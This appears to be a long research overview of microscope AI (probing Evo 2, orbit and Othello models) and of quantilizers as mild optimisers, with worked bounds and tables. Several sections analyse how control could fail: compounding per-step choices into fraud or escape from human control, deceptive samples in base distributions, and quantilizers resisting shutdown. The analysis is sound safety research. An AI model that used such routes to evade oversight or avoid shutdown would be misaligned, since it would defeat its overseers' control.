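The disease probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 variants, and Goodfire reports that it outperformed existing methods. That figure covers many kinds of variant, some of which are probably much easier to judge than others. In a later technical note, Goodfire describes an earlier, smaller test with 9,841 variants that each change one building block of a protein. Two established programs, AlphaMissense and REVEL, scored 0.963 and 0.949, and both beat every newly trained probe. Goodfire recommends in the note calling the method "competitive" with such programs, not better.

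There is less evidence about the explanations. Goodfire had a language model grade 154 of them, and they averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without the information from Evo 2. This suggests that Evo 2's activity adds something useful, but an AI's grades are much weaker evidence than an experiment. Goodfire calls the predictions and explanations hypotheses and says the next step is to test them experimentally.

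The probes also cover only mechanisms that biologists already know about. A prediction about a particular variant may well be new, and could matter a great deal to a family, but it applies known biology to another case. Users have to trust the probes' answers and a language model's summary of them, which makes the system more like a tool AI than a microscope AI.

No independent evaluation seems to have appeared yet, but outsiders can do one because the project's public dataset, *EVEE* (2026), contains the disease score and roughly 4,900 other probe outputs for every variant.

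### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

All these projects assume that a model that predicts well has learned something worth reading. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in a case where the right answer is known. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions, even in solar systems outside its training data.

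Newton's law of gravity makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned this law should need only a few examples to start predicting forces. Vafa and colleagues trained theirs further on examples of forces, and its predictions were poor. They then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions, and applied it to five different samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, including these:

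- cos(cos(2.19 m₁))
- sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The first formula ignores distance. The exact formulas probably mean little, since the program has to return one even when no simple law fits. More importantly, no single law fitted all five samples. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

The same researchers found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on millions of games nearly always suggested legal moves. But when the researchers trained one of these networks further to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the same moves legal. It had apparently kept track of only as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

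In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the design of the orbit network was partly to blame. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It never learned this well, and a network can't work out a force that depends on distance without a good map of space.

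Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the network more stable. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Then they used probes to look for two kinds of knowledge: the shape of a planet's elliptical orbit, which Johannes Kepler discovered, and the force on the planet, which Newton's theory explains. Each figure is the share of the variation that a probe could account for, where 1 is perfect.

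| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

When the network was given a long history of positions, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve. With only two positions it couldn't easily do that, and it represented forces instead.

The result from Liu and colleagues partly answers Vafa and colleagues by showing that an ordinary network can represent the right quantities, though in a simpler simulation and by a different test. A probe can detect a network's representation of a force even if the network doesn't use it, and Liu and colleagues did not check whether their network could apply what it had learned to new tasks.

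The details are not very encouraging for microscope AI. The network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who kept the best predictor would have found ellipses inside it. Ellipses would have been a major discovery in 1600, but they don't explain why planets move as they do. Liu and colleagues tried a history of two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two. They also knew which quantities to probe for, which they list as a limitation. An astronomer who had never heard of force would have had much less to guide the search.

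A network that predicts well therefore may not have learned anything worth extracting. It learns whatever helps with its training task, which may be a deep law, a good rule of thumb or an accident of the data. In physics, researchers could tell these apart because they already knew the law, but the Alzheimer's researchers have no known law to check against, so they have to rely on more patients and laboratory work.

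### Was it worth looking inside?

These results took a lot of expert work. Goodfire's scientists joined Prima Mente's team to find one important signal in one model. Schut and colleagues needed several stages of filtering, and hours of concentration from some of the world's best players, to pass on a handful of chess ideas that nobody can yet describe. The models were also narrow. A chess program and a model of DNA fragments contain much less to misunderstand than a general system trained on most of the internet.

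People can often learn more, and faster, by using a model's outputs than by looking inside it. Broad Institute's *New AI model could speed rare disease diagnosis* reports on popEVE, another model that predicts which genetic variants cause disease. When researchers applied it to about 30,000 undiagnosed patients with severe developmental disorders, it led to a diagnosis in about a third of cases and pointed to 123 genes that nobody had linked to such disorders before. Other laboratories have since confirmed 25 of them. None of the microscope projects has a comparable record of confirmed discoveries.

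The comparison is a little unfair, because popEVE has a different purpose. It can point to a gene without explaining what the gene does, whereas the Alzheimer's project started with a model that already gave good answers and investigated what they were based on. If the fragment-length result holds up, other researchers can study the mechanism, and doctors can use an 11-measurement formula that anyone can inspect. The most demanding work would have been done only once, and millions of patients could benefit. Microscopes look most promising for problems like this, where one insight can be used many times and there is a reliable way to test it.

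These results are not evidence about the safety half of the proposal. In Hubinger's procedure, people first verify that a model is only predicting and then study what it knows. AlphaZero would fail that check because it searches for winning moves, and the genomics and Alzheimer's projects did not include one. Failing or skipping the check hardly matters for models this narrow, but it would matter a great deal for a model capable enough to teach people things across all of science.

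## How does a quantilizer work, and what does it guarantee?

A quantilizer acts in the world, unlike a tool AI or a microscope AI. It chooses at random from the higher-ranked actions in a trusted set. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a paper for a 2016 workshop and proved a limit on how much harm it can do compared with imitating the people it learned from.

### Picking at random from the top

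The designers supply a proxy that scores actions, a base distribution and a number q between 0 and 1. The base distribution gives every action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The system then:

1. ranks the actions by their proxy scores, highest first;
2. works down the ranking, adding up the base probabilities, until the total reaches q;
3. drops every action below that point;
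4. picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If the last action would take the total past q, only the part of its probability that fits counts.

An example from Gans shows how this works. A language model has three possible answers to a request. Two are ordinary, and it gives each of them 49% of the time. The remaining 2% of the time it gives a "hack", an answer that earns a high score for spurious reasons. The good answer is really worth 0.9, the mediocre one 0.6 and the hack 0.4, but their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer starts with the hack, which uses up 2 percentage points, and takes the other 8 from the good answer. It therefore gives the hack 20% of the time and the good answer 80% of the time. Other values of q give these results:

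| q | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Hack | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

When q is 1, the system drops nothing and imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer, except that it still can't choose an action with zero probability under the base distribution. The true value peaks at around q = 0.5 and then falls, but a designer who saw only the scores would have no reason to stop there, because the score rises all the way down the table.

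The system doesn't need a complete list of actions. It could draw 1,000 from a model that imitates people, score them, and pick one of the ten best at random, which approximates q = 0.01. This takes a lot of computation when q is tiny, because each choice requires many more than 1/q draws. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Today's generative models make the sampling easy enough, but finding a trustworthy base distribution is harder.

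MIRI presents quantilizing as a way to make satisficing precise. Satisficers and quantilizers both choose a plan above some threshold, but a quantilizer's choice depends on what people would usually do rather than on which plan it considers first. In MIRI's example, designers ask a system to cure cancer. Giving people another fatal illness would reduce cancer rates and might score well, but it would be a bizarre thing for a medical researcher to do, so a quantilizer that imitates researchers is unlikely to choose it.

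### Why the harm grows by at most 1/q

After dropping the lower-ranked actions, the quantilizer has a fraction q of the base probability left, and it scales this up so that the total is 1 again. Each remaining action becomes 1/q times as likely as before, apart from the one at the cut-off, which may gain less. If D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then for every action

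Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(a), which may be zero but is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of imitating the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can therefore do at most 10 times as much expected harm as the people it imitates, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times as much.

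The proof assumes nothing about the cost except that it is never negative. The designers don't have to know what the harm is or which actions cause it, as long as they have good reason to believe that actions drawn from the base distribution cause little of it on average. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. The person picking will very probably get a good apple, even if they can't tell whether any particular one is good.

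If a catastrophic plan has a cost of 1 and any other plan has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the base distribution contains a million equally likely plans that a person might come up with, and ten of them are catastrophic. Someone who picked a plan at random would cause a catastrophe 1 time in 100,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the 10,000 plans with the highest scores. In the worst case, all ten catastrophic plans are among them, and the risk is 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000. A maximizer always picks the highest-scoring plan, so it is certain to cause a catastrophe if that plan is catastrophic.

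A smaller q gives better scores but raises the limit on the risk. Suppose the average score is 10 points and the number of plans above any given score halves with every 7 extra points.

| q | Plans it picks from | Average score | Highest possible risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 33 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 56 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 79 | 1 in 100 |
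| 0.0001 | 100 | 102 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 125 | Certain |

Each step down the table adds 23 points to the score and multiplies the highest possible risk by ten. The actual risk may be much lower. If the catastrophic plans were scattered through the ranking at random, the risk would average 1 in 100,000 at every q. But Goodhart's law gives some reason to expect harmful shortcuts near the top, so it would be unwise to count on the lower risk.

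The same inequality limits how often a quantilizer can succeed. If people would solve some problem once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will solve it at most once in 100. To make success likely, designers need a q about as small as the share of ordinary plans that succeed. The inequality then guarantees a catastrophe risk of at most 1 in 1,000 only if successful plans are at least 1,000 times as common as catastrophic ones. Taylor and colleagues see the main problem with quantilizers as the difficulty of defining a base distribution whose top 1% will probably solve the task but from which a random action is still safe.

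### Why no other method can promise more

Taylor proved that no method can get the same scores as a quantilizer with less risk if the designers know only the hidden cost's average under the base distribution. Taylor and colleagues call this an adversarial assumption because it means preparing for the least convenient cost function that fits what the designers know.

In the million-plan example, suppose the designers know only that the hidden cost averages at most 1 point per plan. A single plan could account for the whole cost of a million points, and they can't tell which one. A method that picks any one plan 5% of the time therefore risks an expected cost of 50,000 points. To guarantee an expected cost of at most 100 points, a method must pick each plan no more than 1 time in 10,000, so it has to spread its choice over at least 10,000 plans. It gets the highest average score by choosing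 uniformly at random from the 10,000 highest-scoring plans, as a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does.

The randomness is essential. A system told to maximise the score minus a penalty for unusual plans would pick the plan with the highest score, because the million plans are all equally likely and would receive the same penalty. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that methods which choose a single action by weighing optimisation against imitation can do arbitrarily badly when the range of actions is continuous. Any single action then has a base probability of zero, so the average cost puts no limit on the cost of that action.

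A quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring plans, even though they are the most suspicious, because dropping them can raise the risk of catastrophe. If it dropped the top 1,000 of its 10,000 plans, it would have to pick each of the other 9,000 a little more often. The average score would fall, and in the worst case, with all ten catastrophic plans among those 9,000, the risk would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 900. Cutting off the top helps only if the designers know something more. According to a reply to *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023), it can be the best choice if they assume that the proxy loses accuracy faster than in the usual proof.

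### What the score leaves out

The 1/q bound covers only harms the score misses. A score can also miss benefits, and a quantilizer may lose these by dropping the actions that produce them. Carey analyses this by splitting an action's true value into the score and an unstated part, which is everything else the designers care about. The unstated part is negative for a plan that crashes the market and positive for an ordinary habit that has benefits nobody thought to score.

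Carey assumes that the unstated part averages no less than −k under the base distribution, where k is a known number. The idea is that a teacher may forget to mention something important but should at least demonstrate it. The method that guarantees the highest true value then depends on what the score could have missed:

| What the score may have missed | Method with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
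| Unlimited harm, but limited benefit | Quantilizer |
| Unlimited benefit, but limited harm | Maximizer or imitator, depending on the numbers |
| Unlimited harm and unlimited benefit | Imitator |

The stock-trading system belongs in the top row if profit is the only benefit and the unstated part is harm to others. The guaranteed value is then the average score of the top fraction minus k/q. Suppose ordinary traders cause 0.5 million dollars of harm on average, and the top tenth of their plans by profit earn 8 million on average. With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most 0.5/0.1 = 5 million, so the expected value is at least 3 million.

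If the score can also miss benefits of up to some amount b per plan, the guarantee falls by a further b(1 − q)/q. With b at 2 million, that is another 18 million, so the trading system could now lose as much as 15 million on average. The guarantee falls because unscored benefits can offset harm in the average. If most trades do 2 million dollars' worth of unscored good, the rest can do a lot of damage before the average drops to −0.5 million, and the quantilizer may keep the damaging trades while dropping the useful ones.

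As an example of limited harm, suppose a company lets an AI choose a supplier and scores each offer by the money it saves, which the contract fixes. An insurer covers any other loss above £20,000, but a good supplier could bring unscored benefits worth far more than that. If the best offer saves £100,000, a maximizer guarantees a net gain of at least £80,000. If the best tenth of the offers save £60,000 on average, a quantilizer that picks among them guarantees an average of only £40,000. Every offer it picks from could involve the full £20,000 loss, while the offers it excludes could include the ones with large benefits. The quantilizer therefore has the same worst-case loss as the maximizer but saves less money.

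Imitation gives a better guarantee when there is less to gain. Suppose the best offer saves only £22,000, while the company's staff usually save £10,000 and lose at most £5,000 on average in other ways. Copying the staff guarantees £5,000, compared with £2,000 for the maximizer.

Carey proves that when neither harm nor benefit has a limit, only exact imitation offers any guarantee. For example, diplomats might spend half their time pushing for trade deals and half in quiet talks. Unknown to anyone, the pushing raises the risk of war, doing a million points of harm on average, and the talks lower the risk by the same amount. These effects cancel out while the diplomats split their time equally. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that ranks actions by the value of trade deals would drop the talks and do a million points of harm. The million could be any number, so the possible harm has no limit.

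Carey concludes that, in theory, quantilizing offers a useful guarantee only when the unstated benefits have a limit, though it may help in practice in many other cases. Such a limit seems plausible for a narrow task whose main benefits are easy to list. It is much less plausible for a system that advises a government, since ordinary political decisions can prevent disasters that nobody ever hears about. Designers can improve the guarantee by including every large benefit they can think of in the score, which is easier than listing every possible harm but still hard.

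### How small should q be?

*Embedded Agency* suggests choosing an acceptable level of risk and calculating q from it. If c is the average error of the score under the base distribution and r is the largest average error the designers will accept, they set q to c/r. In the example with a million plans, catastrophes have a base rate of 1 in 100,000, so designers who accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 would set q to 0.01.

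Designers who can decide how many points a catastrophe should subtract can instead choose the q with the highest guaranteed value. With the example's scores, the best q is 0.001 if a catastrophe subtracts 1,000 points and 0.1 if it subtracts 100,000. If it subtracts a million or more, the best q is 1, which means settling for imitation. So no single safe value of q suits every task, even when the plans and scores are the same.

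Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, considers a limit on cost a poor way to choose q, because designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. He would measure how reliable the proxy is on ordinary plans and derive q from that. A simplified version goes like this:

1. People rate a random sample of plans from the base distribution by how well they turn out, on a scale from 0 to 1.
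2. The designers train the proxy on some of the ratings and test it on the rest. Suppose its predictions for 10,000 test plans are wrong by 0.02 on average. A standard statistical inequality then lets them be 99% confident that its average error across the whole base distribution is below about 0.035.
3. An error can't be smaller than zero, so the 1/q bound applies to it. A quantilizer's average error is at most 0.035/q.
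4. The designers subtract this from the average predicted value of the top fraction and choose the q that gives the highest result.

The table applies this to some invented predictions. The last three columns give the guaranteed true value for proxies of increasing accuracy.

| q | Average predicted value | Error below 0.035 | Error below 0.002 | Error below 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.365 | 0.398 | 0.400 |
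| 0.5 | 0.55 | **0.480** | 0.546 | 0.549 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.350 | **0.680** | 0.695 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | None | 0.600 | **0.750** |

The best q in each column is in bold. With the least accurate proxy, the designers should drop only the worse half of the plans. A better proxy lets them optimise harder, and Gillen expects the damage from Goodhart's law to stay roughly constant as they do.

In his own, more general version, the proxy gives each plan a range of possible values, with probabilities. The system then chooses the distribution over plans that does best under the least favourable values consistent with the test. The result is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it leaves out the highest-scoring plans because their values are too uncertain.

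This improves on guessing, because designers can measure a proxy's error, at least for plans whose results people can judge. It helps less with rare disasters. If 1 in 100,000 ordinary plans is catastrophic, 10,000 tests have only about a 10% chance of including one. The inequality still holds, because no single error can be larger than 1, the full length of the scale, but the scale has to stretch from a catastrophe to the best possible result. If a catastrophe is vastly worse than anything else, the differences between ordinary plans may be smaller than the margin of error, in which case no q below 1 will look worthwhile.

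Gillen also suggests that a quantilizer that imitates people with q = 0.001 performs roughly as well as the best one in a thousand of them, although he warns against relying on this comparison too much. Researchers can also express the strength of optimisation in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of 1/q. Each halving of q adds one bit. A q of 0.01 is about 6.6 bits, and a q of 0.001 is about 10.

Taylor has suggested a variant called "targeted-impact" quantilization that might ease the trade-off between score and risk. According to MIRI, designers would require the system to have low impact only within a specified, restricted domain, and might gain much of the benefit of maximising without a proportional increase in risk. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* raises the possibility of a quantilizing agent that adjusts its own threshold as it gains experience, but leaves open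 when this could work.

However designers choose q, they will be tempted to lower it later. *Embedded Agency* warns that doing so will seem to improve performance while the risk rises, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. In the example with a million plans, a company that moved from q = 0.01 to q = 0.001 would see its average score rise from 56 to 79. Even if each decision then carried a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe, the company would have about a 37% chance of making 100 decisions without one, and might well conclude that the change was safe. When a reader of Gillen's article raised the same concern, Gillen replied that people may be less tempted to change a calculated value of q than one picked by hand.

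## When does the quantilizer's guarantee fail?

The 1/q bound is mathematically sound, but it limits a quantilizer's harm only relative to its base distribution, and only for one choice at a time. The guarantee is therefore of little use if the base distribution is riskier than the designers think, or if many mildly optimized choices combine to have the effect of one very strongly optimized choice.

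### Where does a safe base distribution come from?

Nobody can write down the probability of every action a sensible person might take. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a language model on human writing, then prompting it to continue a text in which a good person explains how they intend to do the task.

Prompting a language model to write as a good author doesn't guarantee that it will. The model might imitate someone who only believes they are good, or a brilliant biologist whose invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier. Developers can get more useful plans by asking for a more capable author or by lowering q, but either change moves the plans further from what ordinary good people do. The rarest samples may include plans that a deceptive AI would write while posing as a human expert. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other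 optimisers, not to make a language model safer, and that they suit cases where the base distribution is already safe and the task needs only light filtering. That seems right, but designers still have to show that their base distribution is safe.

A very accurate model of one person causes a different problem, because it leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Suppose the model is 99% sure that a doctor will prescribe drug A. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer prescribes drug A at least 90% of the time, however badly that drug scores. With q = 0.01, it may never prescribe drug A, but then all its choices come from the remaining 1%, which probably consists of the doctor's slips and the model's own errors.

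Designers could add variety by asking what the doctor would do in slightly different conditions, for example if she saw the options in another order or had just thought of a random word. This would bring in some of the good plans that people often miss only because they don't think of them. But the changes must not affect what the right decision is. Varying the room temperature is fine when she is choosing a drug, but not when she is deciding whether a patient needs a blanket. Combining the habits of thousands of doctors would add more variety, but some of those doctors would be reckless.

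The guarantee is empty if the base distribution contains too many disastrous actions, regardless of how designers obtain that distribution. If an action drawn at random from it has probability c of causing a catastrophe, the quantilizer's risk is at most c/q. If 1 in 500 dam designs would fail catastrophically, the risk could be as high as 20% with q = 0.01 and 100% with q = 0.002.

*Recursive Quantilizers II* describes a quantilizer that chooses between whole AI systems rather than single actions. In this case, c is probably larger than the q that designers would need. For every system with the values its designers wanted, there should be many with different but equally coherent values, so dangerous systems would be more common than good ones. A commenter on the article proposes sampling only small changes to a system that people already trust. Catastrophic changes would then only need to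 be rare among small changes. But a small change can be catastrophic if it leads the system to rewrite its values later.

### When the model of people is only guessing

Even if the people are completely trustworthy, the quantilizer has to work from a model of them, and the 1/q bound limits its harm relative to the model's harm, not theirs. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain why this matters in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Imagine an assistant who would never send her employer's passwords to a stranger. A statistical model of her can't be certain of that, and in an unfamiliar situation it might give the action a probability of 1 in 1,000. A quantilizer using this model could send the passwords every time with q = 0.001, whereas one using her true probabilities would never send them, whatever its q.

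Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the people's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any program that fits the data, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some new kind of event occurs, then starts to maximise the proxy, so data from before the event can't distinguish the two. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. After the event, the imitator therefore gives maximising behaviour a probability of at least about one in a million, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way.

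Twenty bits is an invented figure, and the real number is probably much larger. If it were 1,000 bits, the behaviour would be far too rare to matter for a quantilizer that makes a single choice. But a system that discards the worse half of its options at each of 1,000 decisions also applies 1,000 bits of optimisation in total.

Cohen and colleagues prove the theorem for a KL penalty, which also keeps a system close to a base distribution. The argument carries over to quantilizers because it concerns the probability that the imitator assigns to the bad behaviour. More data helps surprisingly little, because the description needed to specify something that has never happened before gets longer only extremely slowly as the record of past events grows. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets and still encounter unprecedented road conditions all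 the time.

"RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" proposes an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, and summarises the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". This solves the problem in theory, but nobody can compute such an imitator exactly, and the paper offers no approximation good enough to test. The imitator would also presumably ask for help most often in unfamiliar situations, where people may know least about what to do.

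### Harm that takes a century to appear

Designers also need evidence that ordinary actions do little harm on average. Hospital records can provide this for a surgeon's mistakes, but there are no records of effects that haven't happened yet. A research grant might eventually lead to a cure or a weapon, and even a delayed train can change who meets and which children are born. If these distant effects include enormous harms, the average harm of ordinary actions could also be enormous, so limiting the quantilizer's expected harm to ten times that unknown average would not be a useful guarantee.

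The best reply is that most of these effects cancel out. If every action is as likely to do distant good as distant harm, whatever its score, ranking actions by score won't change the average. This is plausible for delayed trains, but less so for effects connected to the score. A quantilizer that ranks research plans by speed will tend to choose work with fewer safety checks, and the resulting accidents may come decades later. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, which may well be true of actions that affect the distant future.

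Designers could count only the harm that occurs within, say, ten years. They could then estimate the limit from experience, but that limit would no longer cover harm that occurs later.

A quantilizer's limit on improbable outcomes also applies to good ones. *Mild optimization*, a reference page on this family of designs, notes that a quantilizer would probably not achieve good long-run outcomes if they are currently very unlikely.

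### Are there enough good plans near the top?

A quantilizer works well only if its top fraction is mostly useful, safe plans. Among 10,000 equally likely plans, for example, the ten highest-scoring might be harmful, the next 100 useful and safe, and the rest mediocre.

| q | Harmful | Good and safe | Mediocre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

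With q = 0.1 the system is fairly safe but rarely useful, and with q = 0.001 it is always harmful. At a value in between, it usually does well, but its 10% chance of harm may still be far too high. If every high-scoring plan were harmful, no value of q would help, and the designers would need a better proxy.

Designers could instead let the system pick any plan that scores within, say, 5% of the maximum. This would exclude mediocre plans, but if the harmful plans scored 100 and the good ones 90, it would exclude the good ones too.

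A more promising approach is to set an easy task and cap the score. Suppose the task is to make one paperclip, extra paperclips earn nothing, and the designers provide steel and simple machinery. People can be fairly confident that a safe plan exists because they can think of one, and there are probably many similar plans. If 1,000 safe plans and 10 harmful ones all reach the maximum score, and the system picks among them at random, the chance of harm is about 1%, however small q is. This may work for paperclips, but people can't be nearly as confident that a safe plan exists for a task they don't know how to do.

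### Twenty small steps to a disaster

An agent that runs a project makes thousands of choices, and if it quantilizes each one separately, the factors of 1/q can multiply. Consider a fraud that takes 20 steps, such as opening an account, changing an invoice and deleting a record. Suppose an ordinary employee would take each step with probability 0.1, given that they had taken all the earlier ones. The employee then completes the fraud with probability 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so in practice it never happens.

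Now suppose that each step scores higher than any alternative. For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the top tenth of the distribution at each point contains only that step, so the quantilizer takes every step and completes the fraud with certainty. Each choice obeys the 1/q bound, since no step becomes more than ten times as likely, but over 20 steps the fraud as a whole becomes 10²⁰ times as likely.

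| Method | Highest possible chance of the fraud |
|---|---|
| Imitate the employee | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Quantilize each step with q = 0.5 | About 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Quantilize each step with q = 0.1 | 1 |
| Quantilize the whole sequence with q = 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁹ |

Very mild optimisation can also build up. A system that drops only the worst 1% of its options at each of 1,000 decisions could make some sequences of choices about 23,000 times as likely as they would otherwise be.

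However, the factors don't always multiply. If a bank makes 1,000 unrelated loans and the losses add up, quantilizing each loan separately causes at most 1/q times the usual total loss. The danger is harm that depends on a particular combination of choices, as fraud and most plans to escape human control would.

### Choosing a whole policy at once

Designers can restore the guarantee by quantilizing over policies, which are plans for what to do in every possible situation. The system ranks the policies a person might follow and picks one from the top fraction, so the factor of 1/q applies only once.

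This greatly reduces what the system can achieve, because the restriction limits good sequences as much as bad ones. Suppose an engine design needs 20 good ideas in a row, and an engineer has a 10% chance of thinking of each. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make any sequence at most ten times as likely as the engineer would, so it will produce the design with probability 10⁻¹⁹ at most. If that factor of ten is spread evenly over the 20 steps, the system can drop only the worst 11% of its options at each step.

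MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose an agent makes 100 unrelated decisions whose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. Quantilizing each decision with q = 0.01 gains about 2.7 points per decision. Choosing from the top 1% of whole sequences gains only about 0.27 points per decision, because high and low scores largely cancel within each sequence.

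Vanessa Kosoy has developed a compromise for cases in which the harm comes from being in particular situations. The model is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations and the probability that each action leads from one to another. Each situation has a known reward and an unknown penalty. The designers know only that the penalties average at most 1 point under the policy of a trusted person. The guaranteed value of a new policy is then

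average reward − η × R

where R is the largest ratio, over all situations, between how often the new policy is in that situation and how often the person is. The number η sets how heavily the penalties count. With η = 1, a person who earns 10 points has a guaranteed value of 9. A policy that earns 14 points and never makes any situation more than three times as common guarantees at least 11. A policy that earns 20 but makes one rare situation 1,000 times as common guarantees only −980.

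The system can therefore improve many decisions at once, as long as none of the changes takes it into situations a person would hardly ever reach. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that an algorithm can find the best policy of this kind in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In this setting, quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

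The fraud example shows the drawback of this compromise. If each situation includes a record of the steps taken so far, the completed fraud is a separate situation that a person reaches with probability 10⁻²⁰, so the method will avoid it. If the situations include only today's bank balance, the completed fraud may look like an ordinary day. But a list of every possible history would be astronomically long, so an algorithm whose work grows with the list's length would be little help. The method seems best suited to problems like running a warehouse, where designers can list the important situations in advance.

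### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with a short message?

One argument against quantilizers is that they are equivalent to optimisers with limited output, which safety researchers already distrust. Up to a small constant, a quantilizer scores as well as a perfect optimiser that can choose only strategies with descriptions of log₂(1/q) bits, or 10 bits for q = 1/1,024. According to this argument, if limiting a superintelligent optimiser's output to a few bits doesn't make it safe, quantilizing won't either.

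The equivalence works in both directions. If the base distribution gives more weight to strategies with short descriptions, the best 10-bit strategy has a probability of roughly one in a thousand, so a quantilizer that picks from the top thousandth will do about as well. Conversely, in a long list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution, one from the top thousandth will very probably appear among the first 4,096, and an optimiser can identify it by its position, which takes 12 bits.

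The argument is right about the scores, but it adds little about safety beyond the 1/q bound. Ten bits can select one plan from a list of 1,024. If each plan is drawn from a base distribution with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the chance that the list contains a catastrophic plan is only about 1 in 1,000. Even an optimiser that always chose the worst plan on the list would cause a catastrophe with at most that probability, which is also the bound for a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024. The safety of Armstrong and O'Rorke's low-bandwidth oracle similarly depends on who wrote its list of answers.

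The equivalence is still a useful warning that a short message can have very large effects if it refers to something powerful, such as "download the strongest optimiser and run it". It also shows that the bits add up quickly with repeated use. A thousand decisions at 10 bits each come to 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of plain text, which is enough to specify a fairly detailed plan.

### Do quantilizers seek power?

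Limiting optimisation doesn't necessarily remove the tendency to gain power or avoid shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many ways of making decisions, including satisficing and quantilizing, share this tendency.

The video game *Pac-Man* illustrates the idea. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and each is a possible goal. The result for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, so each outcome starts with a probability of one third. The table shows how many goals make survival more likely than death, and how many make death more likely.

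| q | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (a maximizer, in this case) | 4 goals | 0 goals | 2 goals |
| 2/3 | 2 goals | 4 goals | 0 goals |
| 1 (no optimisation) | 6 goals | 0 goals | 0 goals |

More generally, if the set of outcomes that require staying alive contains n copies of the set of outcomes that don't (here n is 2), at least n times as many goals favour survival as favour death.

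With q = 1, the goal has no effect on the system's choice, but Pac-Man still survives two times out of three because he survives in two of the three outcomes. Much of the tendency to survive therefore comes from the uniform base distribution, not from optimisation. That distribution is also very unlike human behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli compare choosing a random outcome to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random, and a driver who can reach any destination is already very capable.

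A different base distribution can change the result. Suppose an AI can accept being switched off or stay on to pursue one of two projects, and the base distribution gives 98% to accepting and 1% to each project. With q = 0.1, the chance that it stays on is 0%, 10% or 20%, depending on how its goal ranks the three options, so it is always much more likely to accept shutdown. With q = 0.01, it stays on for four of the six possible rankings, exactly as a maximizer would.

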